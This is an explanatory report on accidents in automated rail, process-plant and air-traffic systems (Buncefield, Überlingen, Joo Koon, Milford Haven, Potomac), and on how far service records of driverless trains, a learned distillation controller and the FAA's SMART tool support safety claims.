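The gauge had stuck 14 times in the 102 days since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising the gauge to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor, who never found the cause. The supervisors did not record the failures in the defect log, so the operations manager did not know how frequent they were. The gauge was failing at a rate of about 50 times a year. A layer of protection analysis usually assumes one dangerous control failure in ten years, which is about 500 times lower, although supervisors caught the earlier failures before the tank overflowed.

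The gauge and the switch shared no sensor, but they were not fully independent. One contractor looked after both, and the COMAH Competent Authority found that staff relied more on each device because of the other's failings. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because he no longer trusted the gauge. Nobody had ever connected the red emergency stop button on the screen. To stop the pipeline, a supervisor who noticed the problem would have had to telephone another terminal or reach a manual call point on the neighbouring site.

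Comparing the fuel going in with the level on the gauge would have exposed the fault. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the gauge system could already raise an alarm if the level did not move as expected, but that staff had not set up this alarm correctly for Tank 912. The British regulators write that later versions of the system could raise such an alarm, which leaves some doubt about whether the depot's version could.

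### Joo Koon, 2017

On 15 November 2017, a metro train in Singapore hit a stationary train at Joo Koon station. *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018) gives the number of injured as 37 and attributes the collision to a software fault that emerged while two signalling systems were running on one line. The old system located trains with track circuits. The new one, from Thales, communicated with them by radio and kept a protective zone, or bubble, around each train that others could not enter.

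Land Transport Guru's *CBTC Implementation Part 2*, a detailed account on an enthusiasts' website, explains how one train lost its bubble. Before the train joined the main line that morning, its equipment lost contact with the new system's trackside equipment, and the new system placed a substitute bubble around the train, as designed. The train then crossed a set of points that engineers had not yet converted. The new system registered these points as permanently moving, which its designers had not anticipated, and did not carry the bubble across them.

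This had no effect for more than two hours, because the old system controlled the trains on that part of the line. The new one was only running in the background to collect performance data, and drivers could not see its instruments there. At Pioneer station, where the new system took over, the driver noticed a fault and reported it. The control centre decided to take the train out of service and let its passengers off at the next station, Joo Koon. Neither the controllers nor the drivers knew that the train had no bubble. Their training had taught them that at least one would always be in place.

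At Joo Koon, the driver opened the platform doors with a manual switch, which made the signalling system treat the platform as occupied. The following train therefore stopped 36 metres short of the platform. For about a minute, only the door switch kept the trains apart. When the driver closed the doors, the restriction ended and the following train moved off automatically. Ten seconds later it hit the train in front at about 16 km/h.

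The driver of the following train had an emergency stop button but could not use it in time, according to *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018). The minister said the driver could have kept the train from moving if he had known that the bubble could disappear. That is probably right, but the driver had just watched the automatic system stop the train correctly, and then had ten seconds to work out that the system's next action was wrong.

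Thales had connected the background system to the active one only the day before. Until then, the active system would have formed a new bubble around the faulty train when it arrived, as Land Transport Guru explains. Engineers often run a new system in the background to gather evidence before giving it control, and this approach is attractive for learned components too. Its weakness at Joo Koon was that the error did no harm in the background, so nobody had a reason to look for it before the new connection carried it into the system that was driving trains.

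### Independence and deliberate attack

Buncefield and Joo Koon lost their safeguards by accident, but in 2017 malicious software reached a petrochemical plant's safety controllers, the equipment that should shut it down when other controls fail.

Layer of protection analysis multiplies the failure probabilities of the layers, which accounts only for random faults. An intruder who can reach both the control system and the shutdown system can make them fail together, and may have a reason to. A company that claims the two systems are independent therefore needs to examine the network connections between them as well as their sensors, valves and power supplies. An AI adviser that needs data from both systems makes independence harder to establish.

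### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying north over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. A Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying west at the same height, and their paths crossed near Überlingen. The air traffic control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft.

Only one controller was working in the centre, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators. His colleague had gone to rest, a habit the company had tolerated on quiet nights for years. While technicians worked on the centre's systems, the radar computer was running in a fallback mode that did not show conflict warnings on the controller's screen, and the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off. Both controllers said they had no knowledge of the written instructions for this work. The controller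 also had to change workstations to talk to the crew of a delayed Airbus that was approaching a nearby airport on another frequency.

The last two minutes went as follows. TCAS is the onboard collision avoidance system, which both aircraft had.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| **21:33:24** | 128 | A conflict alert sounds at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe |
| **21:33:36** | 116 | Karlsruhe begins calling Zurich; all eleven attempts fail |
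| **21:34:42** | 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| **21:34:49** | 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| **21:34:56** | 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| **21:35:00** | 32 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, and nobody hears it |
| **21:35:03** | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
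| **21:35:10** | 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| **21:35:19** | 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| **21:35:24** | 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| **21:35:32** | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The Tupolev was already starting to descend when the order to climb came. Its copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the order, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot pointed out the second order to climb eight seconds before the collision.

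Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS instruction alone would probably have prevented the accident. At the moment of collision, the Tupolev was 1,110 feet below its original height, so it would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The descent was far too late to maintain the required separation, but the aircraft would have missed each other. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed, they would have moved apart vertically from the start. The Boeing crew correctly followed TCAS and descended into the airspace where the controller had sent the Tupolev.

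The earliest warning came in Karlsruhe, 128 seconds before the collision, when there was still time for an ordinary instruction. Karlsruhe could have broadcast on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required its controllers to coordinate first with the controller responsible, and they could not reach him. Zurich's audible alert matters less than it may seem, because it sounded only after the controller had given his instruction and TCAS had issued the opposite one.

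### Which instruction comes first

Before the accident, a crew could find support for following either TCAS or the air traffic controller when the two conflicted. BFU judged the international and national rules on TCAS, and the instructions from its manufacturer and from airlines, to be incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that regulators in different countries had also interpreted the international wording differently.

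In October 2002, before publishing their final report, the investigators recommended that pilots follow a TCAS order whatever the controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures accordingly in November 2003. The new procedures also forbid pilots to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the order. A controller who learns that a crew is following such an order must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

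Giving the airborne system, TCAS, priority over the controller made technical sense. TCAS recalculates the danger every second, while the controller at Überlingen took nearly eight seconds to speak his first instruction. The TCAS units on the two aircraft also coordinate their orders with each other, and the controller could not see those orders. TCAS equipment could send them to ground stations automatically, but in 2002 nobody had activated that link.

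The rule restrains the controller only once the controller knows about the order. At Überlingen the crew reported the order 23 seconds after receiving it, and the controller did not hear the report. Pilots can also break the rule. On a pilots' forum, Squawk7777 (2013) reposted a news summary of a Swiss investigation into a near collision in 2011. One crew followed TCAS at first and then the controller, and the aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. A forum post is a weak source for the details, but the sequence is close to that at Überlingen, eight years after the rule changed. Engineers later improved the TCAS software too, so that it is better at reversing an order when the other aircraft does not comply.

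### The alarm flood at Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed hours of trouble on the plant. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Liquid built up behind it, entered the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and broke a pipe there. As at Texas City, the displays gave operators no useful overview of the process. The operators also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

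In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE has since used this count in its guidance on alarm handling. If the operators had shared the alarms equally and spent ten seconds on each, they would have needed about 23 minutes. Many of the alarms may have been accurate, but together they made it harder to find the few that could have led the operators to the closed valve. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists among the lessons that alarms should be limited to the number an operator can monitor effectively.

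The most widely used limits on alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body. Its benchmark for steady running is no more than one alarm every ten minutes for each operator, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. In the ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than ten alarms should be manageable and more than 100 are definitely excessive. The Milford Haven operators had about 125 each in ten minutes.

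These figures describe how many alarms an operator can handle but do not measure whether the alarms are the right ones. An operator who receives one alarm every ten minutes has time to consider each. A plant could meet that average even if the alarm for a full tank were missing.

### What an alarm reduction proves

In July 2026, the control system supplier Emerson announced that its software had helped Romania's Petromidia refinery cut its alarms from over 2 million a month to under 50,000 in normal operation, and had brought alarm rates within EEMUA guidance. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery* describes how engineers looked for alarms that sounded constantly or never cleared, then checked proposed changes against plant data from normal running, start-ups and disturbances.

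The reduction is probably a real improvement, because nobody can respond sensibly to two million alarms a month, or 46 a minute. The refinery also now keeps alarm records for nearly two months instead of four or five days, which will help anyone looking for a recurring fault like the sticking gauge at Buncefield.

Whether the refinery meets the benchmark depends on how many operators share the alarms. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so 50,000 alarms amount to about 12 per period across the site. To meet the benchmark, the refinery would need at least 12 operators on duty at all times, sharing the alarms equally. The announcement does not include the number of operator positions.

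A monthly average also hides alarm floods. An operator who receives one alarm every ten minutes receives 4,320 in a 30-day month. Someone who received 4,000 in ordinary running and then all 275 of the Milford Haven alarms in 11 minutes would still be within that average. An assessor judging safety would want to know how many alarms each operator received in the ten minutes after each upset, and how often operators responded correctly.

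An assessor would also want a list of the alarms that engineers removed or changed. Engineers can reduce the number of nuisance alarms by repairing faulty sensors, which improves protection, or by moving alarm limits closer to the danger, which leaves operators less time to respond. The figures come from the software's supplier, and there is no comparison with a similar refinery that made no change. Petromidia ran at 98.1 per cent of capacity in 2025, so the time its operators have to respond to an alarm deserves at least as much attention as the number of alarms.

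### The collision near Reagan airport, 2025

At 8:48 pm on 29 January 2025, an army helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Washington's Reagan National Airport. The collision happened over the Potomac River, about half a mile from the airport, and killed all 67 people on the two aircraft. A year later, the NTSB announced 74 findings and 50 recommendations in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

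In February 2025 the NTSB reported that a conflict alert sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before the impact and could be heard behind the controller's voice on the radio. The controller was asking the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, then told them to pass behind it. Part of that message probably did not reach them because someone in the helicopter was transmitting at the same moment. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the contributing factors included the blocked transmission, the helicopter's excessive height and the limits of both aircraft's collision avoidance systems. TCAS does not order a climb or descent close to the ground, so the airliner's crew received only an alert to nearby traffic.

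The alert did not clearly contradict the controller's plan. The helicopter crew had agreed to keep clear of the jet by sight, so the two aircraft were supposed to pass close to each other, and a convergence alert sounds the same whether the crew has seen the right aircraft or the wrong one. Investigators concluded that the crew were looking at a different aircraft, KTVZ reported from the board's meeting. The controller was overloaded, with the helicopter and airliner positions combined, although the board considered the tower adequately staffed.

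Close encounters were also routine. In March 2025 the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The count does not show how many set off an alert, but any alert sensitive enough to cover them all would have sounded thousands of times before the collision. It would be unfair to conclude that the controller ignored the alert.

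Even an immediate and perfect response would have had only 20 seconds to take effect, including the time for the controller to speak and for the crew to understand and turn the helicopter. The board's main conclusions concerned earlier decisions, including placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failing to act on years of near-miss data. Moving the route would have removed the hazard, whereas a better alert would have given the controller a few more seconds at most.

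### Questions for an AI adviser

Suppose an air navigation provider introduces an AI adviser that recommends clearances, or a refinery installs one that recommends responses to alarms. Its developers can measure how often its advice is right, but the accidents above raise three other questions that the company needs to answer before the adviser enters service.

When instructions conflict, a sensible order of priority would be TCAS first, then the controller, then an automated adviser that looks minutes ahead. TCAS ranks above the controller because it acts in the last seconds, coordinates both aircraft and follows published rules. The adviser ranks below the controller because the controller has time to reject its advice. This order does not resolve conflicts between neighbouring centres. If each has its own adviser, each may propose a turn that is safe only if the other aircraft keeps straight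 on. The two systems would need to exchange their proposals, as TCAS units do, or one controller would need the final decision over both. In a refinery, the shutdown system should act whatever the adviser recommends, because an adviser trained to keep production going could reinforce the mistake of the Milford Haven operators.

Staff need to know when protection is missing. A signal turns red when its track circuit loses power, but nothing warned them when someone left the Buncefield lever down. Silence from a software adviser may mean that there is no conflict or that the software has stopped. The adviser should therefore regularly confirm that it is working, and the display should mark it as unavailable as soon as a confirmation fails to arrive. This is not enough for a learned component, because the software can run normally on traffic or weather outside its operating conditions. Staff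 could also test it with a known conflict at the start of each shift, provided the test leaves nothing switched off afterwards.

The signal that an adviser is out of order also has to reach everyone who depends on it. Aircraft have only one TCAS unit, and at the time of the Überlingen accident the rules allowed an airliner to fly for up to ten days with the unit out of order. The crew may know this while people on the ground still count on the unit.

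How many false warnings people will tolerate depends on how rare the danger is as well as on the quality of the adviser. Suppose 100,000 pairs of aircraft pass each other in a month, and 10 of them would come dangerously close without help. An adviser that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others produces about 100 false warnings, so only 1 warning in 11 is real. If it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, half of its warnings are real. Developers who report only that the adviser "detects every conflict" leave out the share of warnings that are false, which the controller will notice.

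EEMUA 191 suggests a rough limit for refineries of one alarm every ten minutes, or 48 in an eight-hour shift, and this total has to include an advisory system's warnings. Accidents don't provide a comparable figure, because investigators see the one warning that preceded a disaster but seldom the thousands that came to nothing. Experiments can measure how people's responses change as false warnings accumulate, but the tolerable rate also depends on the consequences of obeying a false warning. Needless braking delays a train, while a needless turn can put an aircraft in the path of another.

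## The service record of automated trains, plants and traffic management

A service record compares a system's failures with the hours, journeys or demands over which it worked, whereas accident investigations cover only the occasions when something went wrong. Railways have by far the longest record, because driverless metros have carried passengers since the early 1980s. Learned controllers in chemical plants have been in use for a few years at most, and the US air traffic system began using an AI planning tool in September 2026.

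### Driverless metros

Kobe opened a driverless line in 1981, Lille in 1983 and Vancouver a few years later. By 2018 UITP, the international association of public transport operators, counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities, totalling just over 1,000 kilometres of track.

The best-known accidents involving automated trains are few and varied. In Osaka in 1993, a train failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a train left a terminus in the wrong direction because a broken wire had kept the command to reverse from reaching the motors. Their control units held the last direction they had received, while the rest of the equipment registered the change and cleared the train to leave. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a driver was manually operating an empty train after a breakdown when it collided head-on with an automatic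 one, injuring more than 200 people. In Shanghai in 2022, a passenger died after closing doors trapped her at the platform.

In both the Yokohama and Cambrian line faults, a loss of data left the system in the more dangerous state. The Kuala Lumpur and Joo Koon collisions both happened after a fault had taken a train out of normal automatic running. The four accidents are only those that made international news, so dividing their number by the hours the lines have run would not give an accident rate.

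Much of the safety record of driverless metros is due to how the lines are built. Many run in tunnels or on viaducts, often with platform doors that open only when a train is standing there. Drunk passengers, suicide attempts and dropped phones therefore cause far fewer problems than on an old line with open platforms. Comparing driverless metros with all other metros would attribute the benefits of platform doors to automation. A fairer comparison would be with new lines that have the same doors and a driver, though even then the operators may differ in money and skill.

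### What the proof on Line 14 covered

The developers of Line 14 in Paris, which opened in 1998, used the B method to prove that its safety-critical software met its specification. With this method, developers first describe the software's required behavior using sets and logic, then add detail in steps until a tool can translate the description into ordinary program code. At each step, they must prove that the new version satisfies the previous one.

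A simplified example shows what such a proof involves. Let O be the set of track sections that trains occupy, and B the set that the software treats as blocked. The safety requirement is that every occupied section is also blocked:

O ⊆ B

When the software releases a section s, it removes s from B, the set of blocked sections. The developers must prove that B still contains every section in O, the set of occupied sections, which is true only if s is not in O. If they forgot to make the software check that s is empty before releasing it, the proof fails, and they find the mistake before any train has run.

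However, the software has no direct access to O. It receives D, the set of sections that the detection equipment reports as occupied, so the proof depends on the assumption that O ⊆ D. At Fort Totten, the track circuit reported an occupied section as clear, so proved software would also have sent the second train forward.

Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, later reported that the job took about 115,000 lines of B and 27,800 proofs. The tool completed about 92 per cent of the proofs automatically, and people had to guide the rest. The result was 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work. The developers reported that later testing and the first years of service revealed no errors in the proved code.

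That is their own account, but it is an unusually strong claim, and it combines two complementary kinds of evidence. The proof covers combinations of inputs that may never have come up in service. The years of service test the proof's assumptions about detection and brakes, and whether the specification was right.

### Ore trains and a Swiss valley line

In 2018 the mining company Rio Tinto began running driverless ore trains in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. The trains are about 2.4 kilometres long, and staff supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. By the end of that year the company reported more than a million driverless kilometres. If no dangerous failure occurred over that distance, the rule that n failure-free trials support a failure rate of at most 3/n gives a limit of one per 330,000 kilometres. The network has run for years since then, and an updated distance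 with a list of any failures would support a much stronger claim.

The line belongs to the mining company, carries no passengers and crosses few roads. Even so, a driverless train ran into stationary wagons there in May 2024 and derailed. Nobody was hurt.

*Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains* (Higgins, 2026) describes a 13-kilometre line with ten trains and a new radio-based control system, made by Stadler and approved by the Federal Office of Transport. Once the doors have closed and the driver has authorised departure, the system controls the speed and stops the train at the next station. The line has level crossings, so the driver still watches the track and can intervene. The operator, BLT, also plans to move trains in its new depot with no staff on board by the end of 2026.

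When the service began in early 2026, BLT forecast better punctuality and fewer early departures. Ten months of running would be too short to reveal a rare fault. BLT's trains, like those in Paris and the Pilbara, follow rules that engineers wrote. None of these railways provides evidence about learned software, or about trains that must recognise a person on an open line without human help.

### A learned controller on a distillation column

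The longest public record of a learned component in direct control of a chemical process comes from a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, now owned by ENEOS Materials. The plant makes butadiene for synthetic rubber and has to separate it from substances with nearly the same boiling point. Operators wanted to hold the liquid level in the distillation column steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Changes in the weather kept upsetting this balance, and neither the ordinary control loops nor the plant's more advanced control software could maintain it, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

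The control company Yokogawa proposed reinforcement learning, which trains software, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives measurements, tries an action and gets a score. Over many attempts, the training shifts it towards actions that lead to high scores. Yokogawa developed its version, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. "Dynamic policy programming" steadies the training by limiting how much the agent's behaviour may change between one round of learning and the next. The "kernel" part estimates how promising a situation is from its similarity to situations the agent has already been through. The "factorial" part picks a setting for each valve separately, so for five valves with ten settings each, it considers 50 individual settings instead of 100,000 combinations.

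The score replaces a specification. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at Nara, calls the design of the score the key to the method. If engineers leave something out of the score, such as valve wear, training does not teach the agent to limit it.

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how engineers brought the agent into service in three steps. First, the agent learned on a simulator of the plant. Then operators reviewed the valve settings it proposed and typed them into the plant's everyday control system themselves. Finally, the agent set the valves directly through the same control system. The second step is a better test than the one at Joo Koon, where the new signalling system's error had no effect as long as the system ran in the background, because the operators at Yokkaichi had to look at every setting before they used it.

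The agent then controlled the column for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. After a maintenance shutdown it ran for most of another year, through outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C. In March 2023 the two companies announced its formal adoption. They reported no problems, no product outside specification, and steam use 40 per cent lower than under manual control. The comparison covers the steam that operators had used to hold the level, not the whole plant's steam use.

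If something goes wrong, staff can switch the agent off and return to normal control, and the separate safety instruments stay in place. Operators had doubts at first, and during the 35 days several telephoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the agent, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The published account does not include how often they stopped it, which would have been more useful than plant staff's statement that it is 100 per cent reliable.

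### How far the hours go

After T hours without failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/T. For the 35 days, or 840 hours, the bound is 3.6 × 10⁻³ an hour, or one failure every 12 days. SIL 1, the weakest integrity level, requires a rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, about 360 times lower than that bound.

The table applies the same rule to three of these systems and lists the ENEOS column twice, for the 35 days and for a full year. It assumes that none of them had a dangerous failure, that each Paris and Swiss train runs 18 hours a day, and that Line 14 has had an average of 20 trains in service.

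| Record | Hours | Highest rate it supports (per hour) | Compared with the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ENEOS column, 35-day test** | 840 | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 360 times too high |
| **ENEOS column, one full year** | 8,760 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 34 times too high |
| **Waldenburg line, ten trains for ten months** | 54,000 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 times too high |
| **Paris Line 14, 28 years** | 3.7 million | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Within it, and inside the SIL 2 band |

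Even Line 14's service record is too short to demonstrate the rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour that railways require for functions whose failure could kill many people. That would take about 800 such records, which is why the line's developers needed the proof. The ENEOS column would have to run for 34 years without a dangerous failure to support SIL 1.

Nobody has asked the ENEOS agent to meet SIL 1, because it belongs to the basic process control system and the integrity levels apply to the separate shutdown functions. The failure rate of ordinary control still matters because a layer of protection analysis starts from it. The usual figure of one dangerous failure in ten years comes from long experience with conventional controllers in many plants. One year without a dangerous failure in a learned controller supports only a claim of no more than three failures a year, which is 30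 times the usual figure.

In the earlier example of the vessel that bursts when overfilled, three control failures a year would raise the estimate from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³ bursts a year. The shutdown function would then have to fail on no more than about 1 demand in 6,000, which is SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. A real agent probably fails much less often, since the bound is a worst case. But a company that assumes the usual one failure in ten years in its analysis is relying on the record of a different kind of controller.

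Operating hours also overstate the evidence for a controller on a slow process, because the level in a column may drift for a day without testing the controller. It matters more how many different disturbances the controller has handled, such as a change of feed, a pump trip or a sudden rainstorm on the uninsulated parts. The companies published the temperature range but no list of disturbances.

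### Fadhili, Port Arthur and Ruwais

Yokogawa has since used the same method at a larger plant. At Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, several FKDPP agents control the unit that washes acid gases out of natural gas with a liquid solvent called amine. These gases usually include poisonous hydrogen sulphide, so errors there could have worse consequences than an off-specification batch of butadiene. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, the agents were trained on a detailed simulator, introduced gradually across parts of the unit, and connected to the existing control system in a way that left the safety interlocks intact. In preliminary results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity. Operators also reported far fewer manual interventions, but no before-and-after counts have been published.

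Honeywell is testing AI in the control room at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The software predicts trouble on a delayed coking unit, which breaks heavy oil residue down into lighter products and solid coke. According to BIC Magazine, it forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm.

Twelve minutes is a lot of time for an operator, but the average could come from one warning of 40 minutes and four of 5 minutes. The report gives no number of false forecasts or missed events. Even if the software missed no events, five catches out of five would support only a claim that it catches more than about 55 per cent of such events, because software with a 55 per cent success rate would catch all five one time in twenty. Engineers can measure the time between a forecast and an alarm only if the alarm sounds. If the operator acts on the forecast and no alarm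 sounds, engineers cannot easily tell whether the action prevented an upset or the forecast was false.

At Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, the petrochemical company Borouge has hosted a live demonstration of a more ambitious Honeywell system, which can make some decisions itself as well as recommend them. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) claims potential gains in efficiency and reliability but gives no results. Honeywell expects each operator to cover a wider area, with agents handling abnormal situations. A company that did this would have to reassess any credit its safety calculations give for an operator's response to an alarm, because each operator would have more alarms to cover and less practice with them.

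All of the figures from these four plants come from companies that sell or use the software, and nobody outside those companies has checked them. They may still be accurate, because steam is easy to meter and a refinery has good reason to switch off a controller that spoils its product. But most of them measure savings, which don't show how the software behaves in a rare emergency.

### Planning routes with SMART

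In June 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) awarded Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, an $875 million contract over 12 years for new traffic management software, including SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART analyses schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict congestion, so that planners can change routes and departure times, mostly before aircraft take off.

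SMART makes recommendations, and controllers still keep aircraft apart. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and send proposals to the national command centre in Virginia, which passes them to local facilities, where managers decide whether to use them. Airlines can also decline a new route.

The trial began on 21 September at the three main airports around Washington. In a letter dated 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend the trial. CNA reported that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports and knew of no effort to train staff on the tool. The FAA instead extended the trial to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions that month, and to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November. The second expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, and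 months before the spring 2027 date that the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, had given in August.

On 10 November the FAA reported that 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, fewer than four a day. By its figures these flights were 10 minutes shorter on average, saving about 30 hours in total, and each burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) notes that the agency did not explain how it had calculated the savings or what it had compared the flights with. A route ten minutes shorter than the filed plan might save less than ten minutes, since controllers often give aircraft shortcuts anyway.

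Delta did provide a denominator, saying that FAA facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of 58 recommendations (86 per cent) on 4 November and that 29 Delta flights took new routes that day, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). Those 29 flights were about a sixth of the national total for the first 50 days, so the day was hardly typical. A high acceptance rate can mean either that the advice was good or that busy managers approved it with little scrutiny.

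The Transportation Department's own example was weaker. AviationPros' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* reports that a cargo flight from Tampa reached Dallas 12 minutes early on a route SMART recommended. The department did not give the flight's date or operator, or say how often the tool helped passenger flights there.

None of this is evidence about safety, which the lawmakers had asked about. A planning tool could still contribute to an accident, for instance by sending so many aircraft round a storm that they crowd the sector on the other side. Assessing that risk would require comparing how often traffic exceeded a sector's limit after a reroute with how often it did so on similar days without SMART. Two hundred rerouted flights are far too few to show a difference in collisions, or even in losses of separation.

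Twenty-four House Democrats asked for the validation data again on 24 November, and cited reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace. A week later the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that he said the tool was expanded because users had asked to try it on other routes, and that he had embedded a safety officer in the project. He named no benchmarks when asked which ones would show that SMART was ready to expand. The controllers' union says it had no part in the design or testing.

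### The outage of 13 November

Three days after the national extension, radar data and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 US en-route air traffic control centres, starting at about 3:30 pm Eastern time. The FAA stopped departures across the country until 8:15 pm. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and controllers still had some radar and radio to guide them to landing. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although the FAA does not attribute all the cancellations to the stop.

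The timing made SMART an obvious suspect. That evening Duffy told reporters that it could not have played a part, because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that give controllers their radar picture near airports and en route. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, noted that the investigation was still open at the time. Duffy's certainty was premature, but his reason was sound because it rested on how the systems are connected, which engineers can check in a day, rather than on seven weeks of trouble-free use.

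Later findings support the same conclusion. About 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds had overwhelmed old network equipment. Investigators traced the attempts to a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a new router, and to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked both sites.

On 30 November L3Harris attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The next day Bedford gave Congress a fuller account, reported in Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A technician had first tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When he came back on 13 November, the main fibre line had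 a fault that he did not know about. He forced the change through, and the backup copper line carried the resulting flood of signals into the network. The router's maker maintained that the device had worked as the installer configured it.

These accounts differ over who was at fault, and each comes from an organisation with a stake in the answer. None of them gives SMART any role. The first attempt also failed before the national extension, which makes the timing look like coincidence. As of early December 2026, there is no evidence of a link, and another cause is well supported, though its details remain in dispute.

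The outage is more instructive as an example of a misleading service record. Duffy said that contractors had done the same maintenance thousands of times without such trouble, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. If they had done it 3,000 times, the rule of three over n would support a claim of at most one such failure per 1,000 jobs. At that rate, a programme with thousands of sites could expect one. The record was also less clean than it sounded. In 2009 a technician from Harris, the contractor's predecessor, misconfigured a router and caused an outage that delayed 820 flights.

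### Missing counts, chosen results and changed versions

Companies have little incentive to publish disappointing trials, so published failure rates can be much too low. Suppose 20 plants each try a learned controller for a year and the true rate of dangerous failures is one per plant per year. By chance alone, about 7 of the 20 will have no failure. If only those seven issue press releases, readers see seven plant-years without a failure and calculate, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 0.43 a year. The true rate is more than twice that, even though every press release is accurate.

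Registering trials in advance would prevent this. Regulators could ask each company to declare a trial's length and its definition of a failure before the trial starts, and to publish the outcome whatever it is. Aviation already has similar schemes for incidents, which collect reports from pilots and controllers across the industry. Process companies would probably object that their control methods are commercial secrets, but a count of hours and failures reveals very little about how a column works.

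Changes during service cause a different problem. In 2023 Yokogawa announced that the same AI model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, and presented this as a sign of robustness. It later reported that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, right after that shutdown. Both accounts may be true if the old model could have stayed in use but the engineers preferred a better one. In that case, the 840 hours belong to one version and the following year to another, so they cannot simply be added together. Plant staff were already working on a further model when they gave their interview.

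Line 14 has changed as well, with extensions to the route and a new generation of trains. Railway engineers usually show which parts a change leaves untouched, so that the old record still counts for those parts. With rule-based software, they can trace the effect of a changed line of code. Retraining a neural network can alter its response to any input, so its developers find it much harder to argue that part of the record still applies.

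A service record can also be weaker evidence when the same software is used in a new setting. When the FAA extended SMART to the whole country, its evidence came from seven weeks of autumn weather, mostly in the east, and did not include ice storms in Chicago.

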